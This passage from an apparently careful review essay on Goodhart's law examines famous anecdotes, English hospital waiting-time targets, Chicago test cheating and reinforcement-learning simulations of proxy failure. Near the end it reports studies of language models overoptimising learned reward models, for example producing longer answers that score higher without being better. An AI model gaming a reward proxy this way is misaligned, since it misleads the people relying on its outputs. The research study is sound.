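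The cobra story is better known but has much less evidence to support it. In the usual version, the British government in Delhi paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. When the government cancelled the reward, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after the story in a 2001 book.

Rewards for snakes certainly existed. According to the British Library (2012), Edward Nicholson tried a reward of 8 annas (half a rupee) per cobra at Bangalore in 1873, and one group of villages took up snake hunting with enthusiasm. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, examined the evidence for snake breeding and traced the rumour to Madras, which began paying 2 annas for each venomous snake in 1872. People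 handed in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The bill for a year came to £15,728, and in May 1873 the government restricted the reward to cobras and halved it.

That September a British newspaper reported that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the reward. The writer doubted it, because Madras had so much wild scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. But by 1877 the government of Bombay was treating the allegation as common sense. It declined to raise its own rewards because there could be "little doubt" that this would encourage breeding, but it cited no cases. Officials were relying on something like Goodhart's law a century before Goodhart, with a plausible mechanism but no recorded example.

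In 1887 the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people in two districts, Satara and Ratnagiri, were breeding snakes for the reward. Its secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied that this was "highly improbable", according to the society's report, *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. He had never heard of a cobra breeding in captivity. He thought the rumours probably arose because people who found snakes' eggs kept them until they hatched, hoping to claim the reward if the young were venomous. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office, also dismissed the idea, arguing that venomous snakes took too long to grow for breeding to pay.

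The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", so it isn't neutral, and a lack of records does not prove that nobody bred snakes. But the rumours it traced were about Madras, Bengal and Bombay, not Delhi, and none of the documents it quotes mentions breeders releasing their snakes. Until someone finds better evidence, the cobra story should not count as a case of Goodhart's law.

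Someone who wanted a replacement could easily find one in the same records. The British Library reports that deaths from snake bites in the Madras Presidency rose from 1,033 in 1871/72 to 2,094 in 1872/73, while the government paid for more than a million dead snakes. This looks like reversal, because the proxy and the deaths rose together. But Fayrer called the national returns "very imperfect", and officials who had started paying for snakes may also have started recording deaths more carefully. Accurate figures for snakes killed and deaths recorded could make a good story even if the reward had no effect on deaths.

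Fayrer's objection also shows why it is risky to treat the rats and the cobras as one pattern. A rat can have a litter about three weeks after mating, whereas a cobra takes years to mature. In Hanoi a tail was enough to claim the reward, but in Howrah, near Calcutta, people had to bring in live cobras. Someone who knew only that bounties on pests tend to backfire would have expected the same result in both places.

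The Soviet nail factory is harder to trace. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* published a cartoon, apparently in 1954, in which a worker asks who needs the single giant nail his factory has produced. The manager answers that it doesn't matter, because the factory has fulfilled its plan. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported that a factory on the Volga had switched from small nails to large ones when its quota changed from number to weight.

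The cartoon appeared before the *Newsweek* report, so the nail story may have begun as a joke. But the cartoonist may equally have been exaggerating something real, and there seems to be no factory record to settle it. There is better evidence for the general problem. For example, a plant in Tambov that made chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight. This example makes the same point, but it is less funny and far fewer people repeat it.

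These three stories are not a fair sample of the evidence either. They may be famous partly because people have made them better stories by retelling them. Hacche documented the failure of the money equations in far more detail, but few people repeat his figures.

### The air-conditioner dispute

In April 2022 Wentworth based an argument on the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon. According to *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, it averaged 4.7 stars out of 5, with only four one-star reviews out of 104. But it was a portable unit with one hose, which he thought was a serious flaw. Such a unit takes in air from the room, cools some of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. Warm air then leaks in from outside to replace the air that was blown out. A unit with two hoses mostly avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away.

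Wentworth argued that customers feel the air conditioner's cold air and don't blame it for the warm air that enters elsewhere. None of the reviews he saw mentioned the problem, so manufacturers had no reason to fix it. In terms of Goodhart's law, the rating is the proxy and the goal is how well the machine serves its buyers. He worried more broadly that people would overlook serious problems with AI in the same way.

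Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that people often fail to fix problems but doubted that this was a good example. The air leaving the machine is much hotter than the air outside, so most of the heat it removes stays out. If it is 90°F outdoors, 80°F in the room and 130°F in the exhaust, each unit of exhaust removes heat in proportion to 130 − 80, or 50, and the air that replaces it brings back 90 − 80, or 10. The machine therefore loses a fifth of its cooling. Christiano estimated the loss in practice at 25–30%, and thought many buyers would reasonably accept this for a more convenient machine.

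The two also disagreed about the official efficiency rating, which Christiano expected to account for the leaking air. Wentworth found that 80% of the rating's weight came from a test with outdoor air only 3°F warmer than the room, so leaks hardly affected the result. Christiano accepted that the test was too generous but kept his estimate. He also thought buyers overestimated the machine's value by only about 10%, because they judge it mainly by how cool the room gets. This figure is more relevant to Goodhart's law, since buyers' ratings can already reflect any part of the flaw they notice.

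Wentworth then proposed a test in *Preregistration* (2022). He would attach a second hose made of cardboard to his own one-hose unit and measure how far below the outdoor temperature it kept a bedroom. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50%, and his median guess was that the difference would double. Christiano's estimate implied an increase of 33–43%.

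Wentworth acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the example. He wrote that being right about it would be only weak evidence that such problems are common, but being wrong would be real evidence against his view. This is sensible because people usually choose examples that fit their theory, whether or not the theory is generally true, so an example that turns out not to fit is more informative.

Both predictions were too high. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, which Wentworth published that June, reports an improvement of 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But he had also measured the room with the machine off, and it was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors. The room was either slow to warm up or kept cool by the spaces around it, so much of the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures did not come from the air conditioner. He therefore used the indoor temperature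 with the machine off as his baseline, and found that two hoses cooled the room about twice as much as one.

A commenter pointed out that Wentworth had taken the measurement with the machine off in the evening, when it was 82°F outside, while the outside temperature was 85–88°F for most of the testing. Adjusting for this difference reduced the advantage considerably.

| Measure of cooling | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
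|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Preregistered, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Wentworth's reanalysis, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |
| Commenter's correction, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| Commenter's correction, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |

Another reader used a simple model of how the room warmed and cooled, and also found that two hoses were nearly twice as good. But someone else noted that buildings take about a day to respond fully to a change in temperature, so tests lasting an hour or less could not be very precise. Christiano eventually raised his estimate of the loss to 35–40%, mainly because of humidity, which would make two hoses about 54–67% better.

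The second hose probably helps more than the preregistered figures suggest, but the experiment does not show how much more. Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of his reanalysis because he had chosen it after seeing the results. If the first figure had been 60%, he would have had less reason to look for faults in the measurement. The preference that leads people to list mostly failures can therefore also affect how they analyse a single example.

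It is also unclear whether buyers were making a mistake. Even with one hose, the bedroom reached about 66°F, colder than many people want. One commenter knowingly bought a one-hose unit because it was cheaper and easier to move. Wentworth argued that a second hose would add at most $20 to a $300–500 machine, but the same commenter pointed out that a two-hose design also needs another fan and more ducting.

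A Dutch commenter found that only 3 of the 694 models at a large online shop had two hoses, and took this as strong evidence that the market was meeting people's needs. But the shop would stock much the same models if its customers had failed to notice the problem. Distinguishing the two explanations would require finding out what buyers chose once they understood the problem.

### Whether finding one case shows that there are many

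Wentworth concluded that products with serious flaws that most buyers miss can't be very rare, "otherwise we wouldn't have found one". Whether this follows depends on how many products people had considered before they found one with such a flaw. If he had picked a single product at random and it had turned out to have one, that would be good evidence that such flaws are not rare, because if fewer than 5% of products had them, he would have had less than a 5% chance of picking a flawed product.

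But he had cherry-picked the air conditioner, and most people come across thousands of products. If one product in a thousand has such a flaw, someone who considers 3,000 of them has about a 95% chance of meeting at least one, though they may not recognise it. If thousands of people are looking and only those who find a flaw write about it, an example will appear even if such flaws are much rarer.

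One product in a thousand is still a lot of products, which may be enough to support Wentworth's warning that people overlook serious problems. But a rate that low can't establish Goodhart's law, which is about what usually happens when people pursue a proxy.

His search was also biased toward products that people buy for convenience. A commenter noted that the most efficient cooling systems usually need professional installation, and many are sold as heat pumps, so a search for air conditioners on Amazon mostly misses them.

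Wentworth also cites other examples, including charities with little impact and business software that impresses managers more than it helps its users. Most have the same weakness, because he chose them to illustrate his point. His claim that less than half of medical research replicates is more useful, because it is a rate and therefore counts the successes too. To get a similar rate for consumer products, someone could draw fifty top-rated items at random, decide in advance what would count as a serious hidden flaw, and test them all.

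## How often proxies fail when every case is counted

Some researchers have studied proxies without picking out only the failures. Economists looked at English hospitals with waiting-time targets and Chicago schools with high-stakes tests, and computer scientists looked at thousands of randomly generated proxies. They found plenty of manipulation, but less harm than one would expect from the familiar stories.

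### Waiting lists in England

In 2000 the English government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for a non-emergency hospital admission. It then lowered the limit in stages, to six months by December 2005. It published every hospital's results, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had the same health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the new regime. The study compared the change in each country's waits between 1997 and 2004, so any difference between the countries that stayed constant would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days.

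Most of the 13-day difference came from Scottish waits getting longer. The regression results imply that the English average fell by four or five days while the Scottish average rose by about eight. The targets therefore account for all 13 days only if English waits would have grown as Scotland's did without them. This is plausible, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the regime, followed a similar trend to Scotland's.

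Hospitals could improve their official figures without treating anyone sooner. If a patient was unwell or could not attend, a hospital could suspend them from the list, and the suspended time did not count. It could also remove patients altogether. This resembles the surgical department's reassessments. But Propper and colleagues counted the days from the decision to admit a patient until the admission, so suspending people could not have produced the fall they found.

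They also checked whether hospitals had neglected other work. Relative to Scotland, non-emergency admissions rose by 11%, and hospitals neither discharged these patients sooner nor admitted fewer emergencies. Deaths within 30 days of admission did not rise, and among heart attack patients they fell by 2.1 percentage points, from an average of about 16%. The targets probably did not cause this fall, since heart attack patients are not admitted from a waiting list. Within England, hospitals under more pressure from the targets had neither higher nor lower death rates than other hospitals. The death rates are therefore better evidence that the targets did no great harm than that they saved lives.

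Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the waiting-time limit unless treated within three months. For each extra percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended 8 more. Someone collecting examples of Goodhart's law could have reported only the 22 extra patients who were no longer counted and omitted the 40 extra who were treated.

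Some of the removals and suspensions were probably legitimate, because a hospital that checks its list carefully will find people who have moved away or no longer need an operation. But Propper and colleagues acknowledge that a hospital may never have treated the patients it removed, and their death figures cover only patients the hospital did treat. They also could not settle whether urgent patients waited longer, because the two countries had begun to diverge on this before the targets started.

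Waits became shorter as hospitals treated more people, so there is no sign of decoupling or reversal in the first four years. A shortfall is still possible, but testing for one would require a third group of hospitals that pursued patients' health directly and just as hard, and no such group existed.

### Gaming and improvement together

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, reached a gloomier conclusion about the same regime, which by then covered about 600 health service organisations and many targets besides waiting lists. They accepted that the reported improvements were dramatic but doubted how much of the improvement was real. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

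Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Some services recorded suspiciously many responses just under eight minutes and very few just over. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital trusts (the organisations that run public hospitals) found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

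A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years. If the clinic's goal was to protect patients' sight, this is a case of reversal in a single clinic.

Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the targets, depending on the investigation. They note that nobody had audited the figures systematically and that evidence of gaming usually emerged by chance. The range counts organisations that manipulated anything at all, so a hospital that altered ten records would count the same as one that altered a thousand. It therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement was false.

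In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E), but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The official figure was probably too high. But only 69% of patients had reported waits under four hours in a survey two years earlier, so if both surveys are reliable, care did become faster, though not as fast as hospitals claimed.

The University of Oxford's news item *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited* overstates the paper's result, describing it as having found that managing by targets "always creates gaming". Three years after the paper, in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan himself answered "No" and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. The two positions are compatible, because people can game a measure in some places while it still improves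 the system overall.

More evidence of this comes from A&E, where the government limited patients' stays to four hours. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. Waits became much shorter between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. But every trust faced the target, so they had no English hospitals without it for comparison.

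The target did affect how staff behaved. The King's Fund, a health think tank, reports figures from 2009 showing that 66% of patients admitted from A&E went to a ward in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline. Among all A&E patients, 21% left in those ten minutes. Medical need alone is unlikely to explain why so many admissions happened just before the deadline.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this bunching to estimate the target's effects. The general method uses waits far from the deadline to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without the target, then compares that estimate with when patients actually left. They found that the target shortened the affected waits by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them. Yet deaths fell by 14%, and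 the pattern across more and less severe cases suggested that the shorter waits were responsible. If they are right, a cluster of departures just before a deadline is good evidence that staff are responding to a target, but not that patients are worse off.

Other studies are less favourable. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the Office of Health Economics, describes a study of 161 English trusts in which shorter average waits went with higher readmission rates. Nearly full hospitals may have kept waits down by sending some patients home too early. This correlation doesn't show that targets caused the readmissions, but if they did, a study of deaths could miss that harm.

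A later target required hospitals to treat patients within 18 weeks. According to Medical Xpress (2023), researchers found signs that hospital trusts tried to meet the target when they were close to it but not when they were far from it. The effect disappeared during the pandemic, when hardly any hospital could have met the target. The researchers suspect that trusts sometimes chose which patients to treat based on the target instead of need, although they did not design the study to test motives.

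Propper and colleagues suggest why the earlier targets may have caused less of this. A manager with a fixed limit can let patients wait until just before they reach it. If the limit drops by three months every year, those same patients will soon exceed the next one. The English results may therefore depend on how the government designed its targets, so other waiting-time targets may not work as well.

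### Cheating in Chicago

In 1996 new leaders of Chicago's public schools made test scores much more important, especially for low-achieving pupils. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt tried to find out how often teachers or administrators responded by cheating. They had every answer pupils gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000. After they excluded incomplete records and very small classes, more than 700,000 pupil records remained.

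Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. If a teacher changes pupils' answers, the class should make an unusually large gain one year and little or no gain the next, because the pupils have not learned more. The answer sheets may also contain suspicious patterns, such as a block of identical answers to hard questions. In most classrooms these two signs were largely unrelated. But among classrooms with the most suspicious answers, sudden jumps in scores were far more common than usual, and Jacob and Levitt treated the excess as cheating.

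The method detected cheating on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on how extreme a pattern had to be to count as suspicious. These rates are a minimum because the method misses some cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated changing six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the change less than 60% of the time. When they simulated changing three answers for a quarter of the class, it detected only 4% of cases. It found no cheating in artificial classes of pupils who had never sat together, so false alarms seem to be a smaller problem.

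After 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms, where the new policy mattered most, but not in classrooms with average or better pupils. This is some of the best evidence for the comparative version of Goodhart's law, which claims that putting more pressure on a measure corrupts it more. The other classrooms provide a comparison because they were in the same city and took the same test, but the pressure on them increased less.

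*Catching Cheating Teachers* describes how the two economists checked their method in 2002, when the schools let them retest more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores dropped a lot in the classrooms they had suspected, while the others kept their gains. Rising scores in the suspected classrooms had therefore not meant more learning, which is decoupling. The gains in the other classrooms were the pupils' own work, but a retest cannot show whether they came from a broad education or from practising the kinds of questions on the test.

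The Chicago Reporter, probably covering an earlier version of the research, reported that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the citywide rise in scores. The rest could have come from better teaching, coaching, or schools placing more weak pupils in special education, where their scores might not count. An estimate of cheating cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it would be wrong to say that the test failed in 5% of classrooms or worked in 95%.

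### Random proxies

Researchers can only estimate health or learning, but in a simulation they can define the goal and measure it exactly. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to count failures among proxies that nobody had picked for being good or bad. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward.

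The researchers created many small artificial worlds, including square grids of up to 14 by 14, grids with a cliff that the program could slip off, branching trees, and worlds with up to 512 situations and random connections between them. In each world they drew two reward functions at random and treated one as the goal. They then mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies, ranging from very close to the goal to almost unrelated to it. They trained programs on each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded how much of the goal each program achieved.

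The goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues fairly call this "common (albeit not universal)", but their section heading calls the effect "pervasive", even though about four in five experiments showed no reversal. They counted any fall from the highest point reached, however small, so some of the 19.3% may have been trivial, and a program could count as a failure while still doing much better than it had at the start. The figure excludes experiments in which the goal only levelled off or ended up short of its best possible value, so it doesn't measure how common decoupling and shortfall were.

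The failure rate can depend heavily on how researchers choose the proxies. Karwowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Alexander Pan and two others built faulty proxies by hand for several environments, and most of the proxies led to unintended behaviour. The two studies defined failure differently, but the higher rate in the earlier one is unsurprising because its proxies were built to study failure.

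The simulations also led to an explanation of why the goal falls in some runs and not others. We can describe a program's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. If we treat these frequencies as coordinates, each possible behaviour is a point, and together the points fill a shape with flat sides. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and moving further in that direction earns more of the reward. Training a program roughly amounts to moving through the shape in whatever direction increases the proxy fastest.

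In a hypothetical triangular field, one fence runs 600 metres east from a corner, another runs 600 metres north from the same corner, and a third joins their far ends. The goal is to get as far north as possible. A walker starts where the first two fences meet and follows a proxy that gives two points for every 100 metres east and one point for every 100 metres north.

The score rises fastest if the walker heads mostly east and slightly north, so the goal improves at first. The walker reaches the diagonal fence 400 metres east and 200 metres north of the corner, with 10 points. The only way to score more is to follow the fence south-east, gaining two points and losing one for every 100 metres east. The walker ends in the eastern corner with 12 points and no progress north.

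Now suppose the points are swapped, with one for every 100 metres east and two for every 100 metres north. The walker reaches the fence 200 metres east and 400 metres north. Following the fence north-west now raises the score, so the walker finishes in the northern corner, the best place in the field.

Both proxies improve the goal at first, so results from the open field would support using either. The difference appears only when the walker reaches the fence and can no longer get more of everything. There, a proxy that points closer to the goal is less likely to lead away from it, which is why close proxies failed less often in the simulations. More pressure increases the risk because a program that keeps going meets more boundaries, and each stretch of its path points further from the proxy's original direction. The surgical department reached such a boundary when its evening sessions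 were full and it could improve the figure only by using up surgeons' time.

Karwowski and colleagues used the explanation to design a rule for stopping early. Anyone who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the goal can work out when further gains in the proxy might start to lower the goal. The rule prevented every reversal in the simulations, which supports the explanation, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. In the field, it would stop both walkers at the diagonal fence, which would save the one heading for the eastern corner but make the other miss the last 200 metres north.

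A year earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had chosen one reward function as a "gold standard" of quality, trained reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. Quality, as measured by the gold standard, eventually fell. According to Karwowski and colleagues, this effect was weaker when the reward model was larger or had more training data. The language models were much less capable than those of 2026, so the results are more useful for learning what makes a proxy robust than for estimating how often current systems fail.

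### What is the population?

None of these figures is a general failure rate for proxies, and averaging them would not produce one, because each study counted different things.

| What researchers counted | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 41 English hospital trusts | Deliberate misreporting of waiting lists | 7% |
| English ambulance services | Evidence of "corrected" response times | About 33% |
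| Over 35,000 Chicago classrooms, each in one year | Cheating on at least one of four tests | 3.4–5.6% |
| 30,400 results from simulations | Any fall in the goal from its highest point | 19.3% |

Only the simulations measured whether the goal fell. The other figures are rates of dishonesty, and a proxy can fail even when everyone is honest. A teacher who drops history to spend more time preparing pupils for a reading test has broken no rules, but the pupils may learn less overall.

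It is also unclear what should count as one proxy. The English waiting-time target could be one proxy that worked fairly well, or several hundred, one for each hospital, some of which failed. The failure rate may also depend on how long each proxy is studied. Propper and colleagues' comparison with Scotland ends in 2004, and a measure that works for four years may still fail in the tenth.

Counting every hospital avoids selecting only the scandals, but waiting times were themselves selected as the measure to study. The English government targeted them because they were long and most people wanted them shorter. Propper and colleagues studied them to find out whether targets might work where people widely agreed that performance had to improve. Waiting times may therefore be an unusually favourable case for targets. Researchers who study cheating, by contrast, look at tests where they suspect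 it.

A general failure rate would require a list of every proxy that people use as a target, and nobody has one. The list would have to include the fuel gauge in every car, because a driver who wants enough petrol for a journey fills the tank until the needle points to "full". This nearly always works, so including fuel gauges would bring the failure rate close to zero. The rate would be much higher if the list included only measures that decide people's pay or jobs. Both figures could be accurate, but neither would be the failure rate for proxies in general.

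Researchers could study a narrower list, such as the performance targets that the British Treasury attached to government departments' budgets from 1998, including about ten for health care. They could find an independent measure of each target's purpose and count how often the goal stopped improving or got worse. The result would apply only to British government targets of that period, but it would be more useful to a minister considering a new target than an average that included unrelated proxies such as fuel gauges.

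## What the proposed causal mechanisms predict

A causal mechanism might help a minister predict which of next year's targets will fail, if it depends on conditions that somebody can check before the target takes effect. Knowing how often past government targets failed would not help with that prediction. The main proposed mechanisms are that pursuing the proxy uses up resources the goal also needs, that the proxy is only a symptom or side effect of the goal, and that people change their behaviour once the measure matters to them.

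### Trade-offs

A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* suggested a simple model of a trade-off. Someone chooses two nonnegative quantities, x and y. The goal is to maximize x + y, but y is hard to measure, so the proxy is x. Resources are limited, so x² + y² cannot exceed 2.

On a graph, the possible choices fill a quarter of a disc. On its curved edge, getting more x means giving up some y. The table shows the choices of someone who starts on that edge and keeps raising x.

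| x | y | Goal (x + y) | y lost per extra unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.82 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.32 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | Rises without limit |

The goal rises as long as an extra unit of x reduces y by less than one unit. Beyond (1, 1), it reduces y by more than one, so the goal falls. Once x passes 1.32, the goal is lower than it was at the start. The walker in the triangular field had the same problem once they reached the diagonal fence.

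The commenter's version allowed only points on the edge of the disc. Someone replied that this made it unclear why x would have seemed a good proxy. If points inside the disc are also allowed, raising x while leaving y alone raises the goal by the same amount, so x looks like an excellent proxy. Starting from (0.2, 0.2), a person can raise x to 1.4, and the goal from 0.4 to 1.6, before reaching the edge. Pushing x to its maximum then reverses some of the gain, lowering the goal to 1.41, which is still far above the starting value of 0.4.

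Whether a proxy does net harm therefore depends on where people start, and Wentworth's post gives a reason to expect them to start near the edge. His example is a nail factory where the goal is the economic value of the nails and the proxy is their number. Value depends on number, size and strength. Adding a machine affects value only by producing more nails, so the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy. But a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller, so the number is a bad guide to choosing moulds. If every decision affected value only through the number of nails, the proxy would be a bottleneck, and this kind of failure could not occur.

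If the factory had been set up at random, its mould would be as likely to be too big as too small. In a factory making giant, useless nails, a smaller mould would improve both their number and their size. Wentworth therefore expects no failure in randomly built systems, at least at first. Real factories are different because managers quickly agree to any change that improves one thing without making another worse. Once they have made all such changes, the factory is at a Pareto optimum, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. The sales department then has to argue for more nails against a quality department that wants better ones.

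Wentworth says that pushing the proxy further from a Pareto optimum will harm "all the other objectives", but a Pareto optimum guarantees only that at least one of them will get worse. The goal may not suffer immediately either. He points out that a factory with a perfectionist culture might be making too few nails, so a target for the number of nails would help until it was pushed too far.

His assumption that real organisations can no longer improve one outcome without worsening another is testable, and it may not hold in public services. English hospitals that faced waiting-time targets admitted more patients from their lists without admitting fewer emergencies. They either had slack to use up or found extra resources. In both cases they were inside the disc, not on its edge, so the trade-off account predicts no failure.

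### The fact missing from Armstrong's argument

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong argued that anyone who expects reversal must know something special about the goal and the proxy. The disc shows what that knowledge could be. If the proxy is x and the goal is x + y, his mirrored goal is 2x − (x + y), or x − y. While y is fixed, an extra unit of x adds one unit to the proxy, the goal and the mirrored goal. On the edge they diverge, because the loss of y subtracts from the goal and adds to the mirrored goal.

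So the missing fact may be that proxies tend to leave out things that people want and that use resources. This is plausible because people seldom spend time and money on things they would rather be without. A hospital probably had a reason for doing whatever it gives up to improve its figures. Earlier improvements also favour the goal over its mirror image, x − y, because someone who had wanted x − y from the beginning would already have moved to (1.41, 0) and would face no trade-off.

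Trade-offs still don't guarantee a reversal. Neth gives an example in which x + y cannot exceed 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy reduces x to zero, but each unit of y displaces only one unit of x and adds twice as much to the goal. The goal therefore reaches 10, its maximum.

Neth also discusses a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed that if everything uses up resources, maximizing a proxy reduces whatever it leaves out to the lowest possible level. This does no harm in Neth's example but does some in the disc. It would do far more there if the goal were x multiplied by y, which would start at about 0.66, rise to 1 and end at zero. This is a simple case of Armstrong's fragility of value, since losing either x or y makes the other worthless.

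Forecasting a reversal therefore requires knowing what the proxy leaves out, how much of that will be lost with each gain in the proxy, and how much the loss matters. People can often answer the first question before setting a target, but they may only be able to guess at the other two.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists studied the same trade-off decades earlier as a problem about pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. One example was an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach the basic skills in the test.

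In the model, teachers divide their effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order skills, which it can't. They enjoy their work up to a point, so they teach some of both even without a bonus. When the school starts to pay for basic skills, teachers put more effort into those, and this changes how burdensome they find teaching higher-order skills.

If the measure is exact, the best bonus for a unit of basic-skills teaching is its value to the school minus the value of the unmeasured teaching it displaces. This is B₁ − dB₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of another unit of basic-skills and unmeasured teaching, respectively, and d is how much unmeasured teaching each extra basic-skills unit displaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom calculate d from the teacher's costs of effort.

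Suppose measured teaching of basic skills and unmeasured teaching are each worth 1 per unit to the school. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces 0.6 units of unmeasured teaching, the school gains 0.4, so the bonus should be 0.4. If it displaces one unit, the bonus should be zero. If it displaces more than one unit, the school would do best to penalise measured teaching. If the measure is noisy and teachers dislike risk, any bonus should be smaller, because it would make their pay depend partly on luck.

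But d can also be negative. Teaching pupils to build an argument may be easier if they read fluently, so a teacher who puts more effort into reading might also choose to teach more argument. If each unit of measured teaching brings an extra half unit of the unmeasured kind, the goal rises by 1.5 for every unit of the proxy. In this reverse case, the school should pay a larger bonus than if the two kinds of work were unrelated. Since an hour spent on one task is not available for another, d is probably positive in most jobs, but its sign has to be checked.

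Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case. A homeowner wants a builder to work quickly and carefully, but only speed is easy to measure. If the builder has no preference about how to divide the time, even a tiny bonus for speed will lead them to spend none of it on care, and a job done with no care is worthless. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed price. Real builders presumably take some pride in their work, so a small bonus would do less damage than the model predicts. But the model does explain why bonuses or penalties for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and rare in home remodelling.

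An employer can also avoid the problem by dividing the work differently. If one teacher teaches basic skills and another teaches everything else, the school can pay the first by results without tempting them to neglect other subjects.

### Symptoms and side effects

A proxy can also fail when nothing is scarce. In the diagrams below, C is a factor other than the proxy and the goal, and each arrow points from cause to effect.

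| Relationship | Diagram | What happens to the goal if someone raises the proxy directly |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy causes the goal | U → V | It rises |
| The proxy is a symptom of the goal | V → U | Nothing |
| The proxy and the goal share a cause | U ← C → V | Nothing |

All three produce a correlation, so past data on U and V alone may not distinguish them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of a shared cause. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to score long answers highly. A language model trained to maximize that score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

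A simple example shows the difference between finding a high score and creating one. Suppose U and V each equal C plus a separate random error, where C and both errors are independent, average zero and have the same spread. If someone finds a case where U is 3, the best estimate of V is 1.5, because half of the score is probably due to C. If someone takes an ordinary case and sets U to 3 by hand, the best estimate of V is still zero.

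Raising C by 3 would raise both U and V by 3 on average, so a proxy with a shared cause works well for anyone who acts on that cause. But as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, if someone fixes C at a high value everywhere, U and V vary only because of their separate errors, and the correlation between them disappears. As with the thermostat, the regularity collapses even though the control worked, so a collapse in the correlation does not by itself show that a policy failed.

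Manheim and Garrabrant also consider a chain in which the goal affects an intermediate variable, which in turn affects the measure. For example, a pupil's knowledge affects the answers on the sheet, and the answers determine the score. The Chicago teachers who changed pupils' answers intervened in the middle of this chain, which raised the scores without changing what the pupils knew.

Gaming can make a proxy unreliable only if people can raise the proxy without advancing the goal. A fuel gauge keeps working as a target because most drivers have no practical way to raise the reading except by adding petrol. A test that nobody could coach for or cheat on would also keep working, because students could raise their scores only by learning the subject.

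If people move the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, the goal should stay flat from the start. In the trade-off model, the goal rises first and falls later, so the timing of a failure gives some evidence about its cause. If the proxy is only a symptom, there is also no reason to expect the goal to fall, unless moving the proxy uses up something valuable, such as surgeons' time, in which case the fall comes from a trade-off.

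In *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a machine-learning system that ignores the causal structure of its data can end up with a proxy that departs from the goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, where a third factor influences both the proxy and the goal; what they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascade, which they adapt from earlier work.

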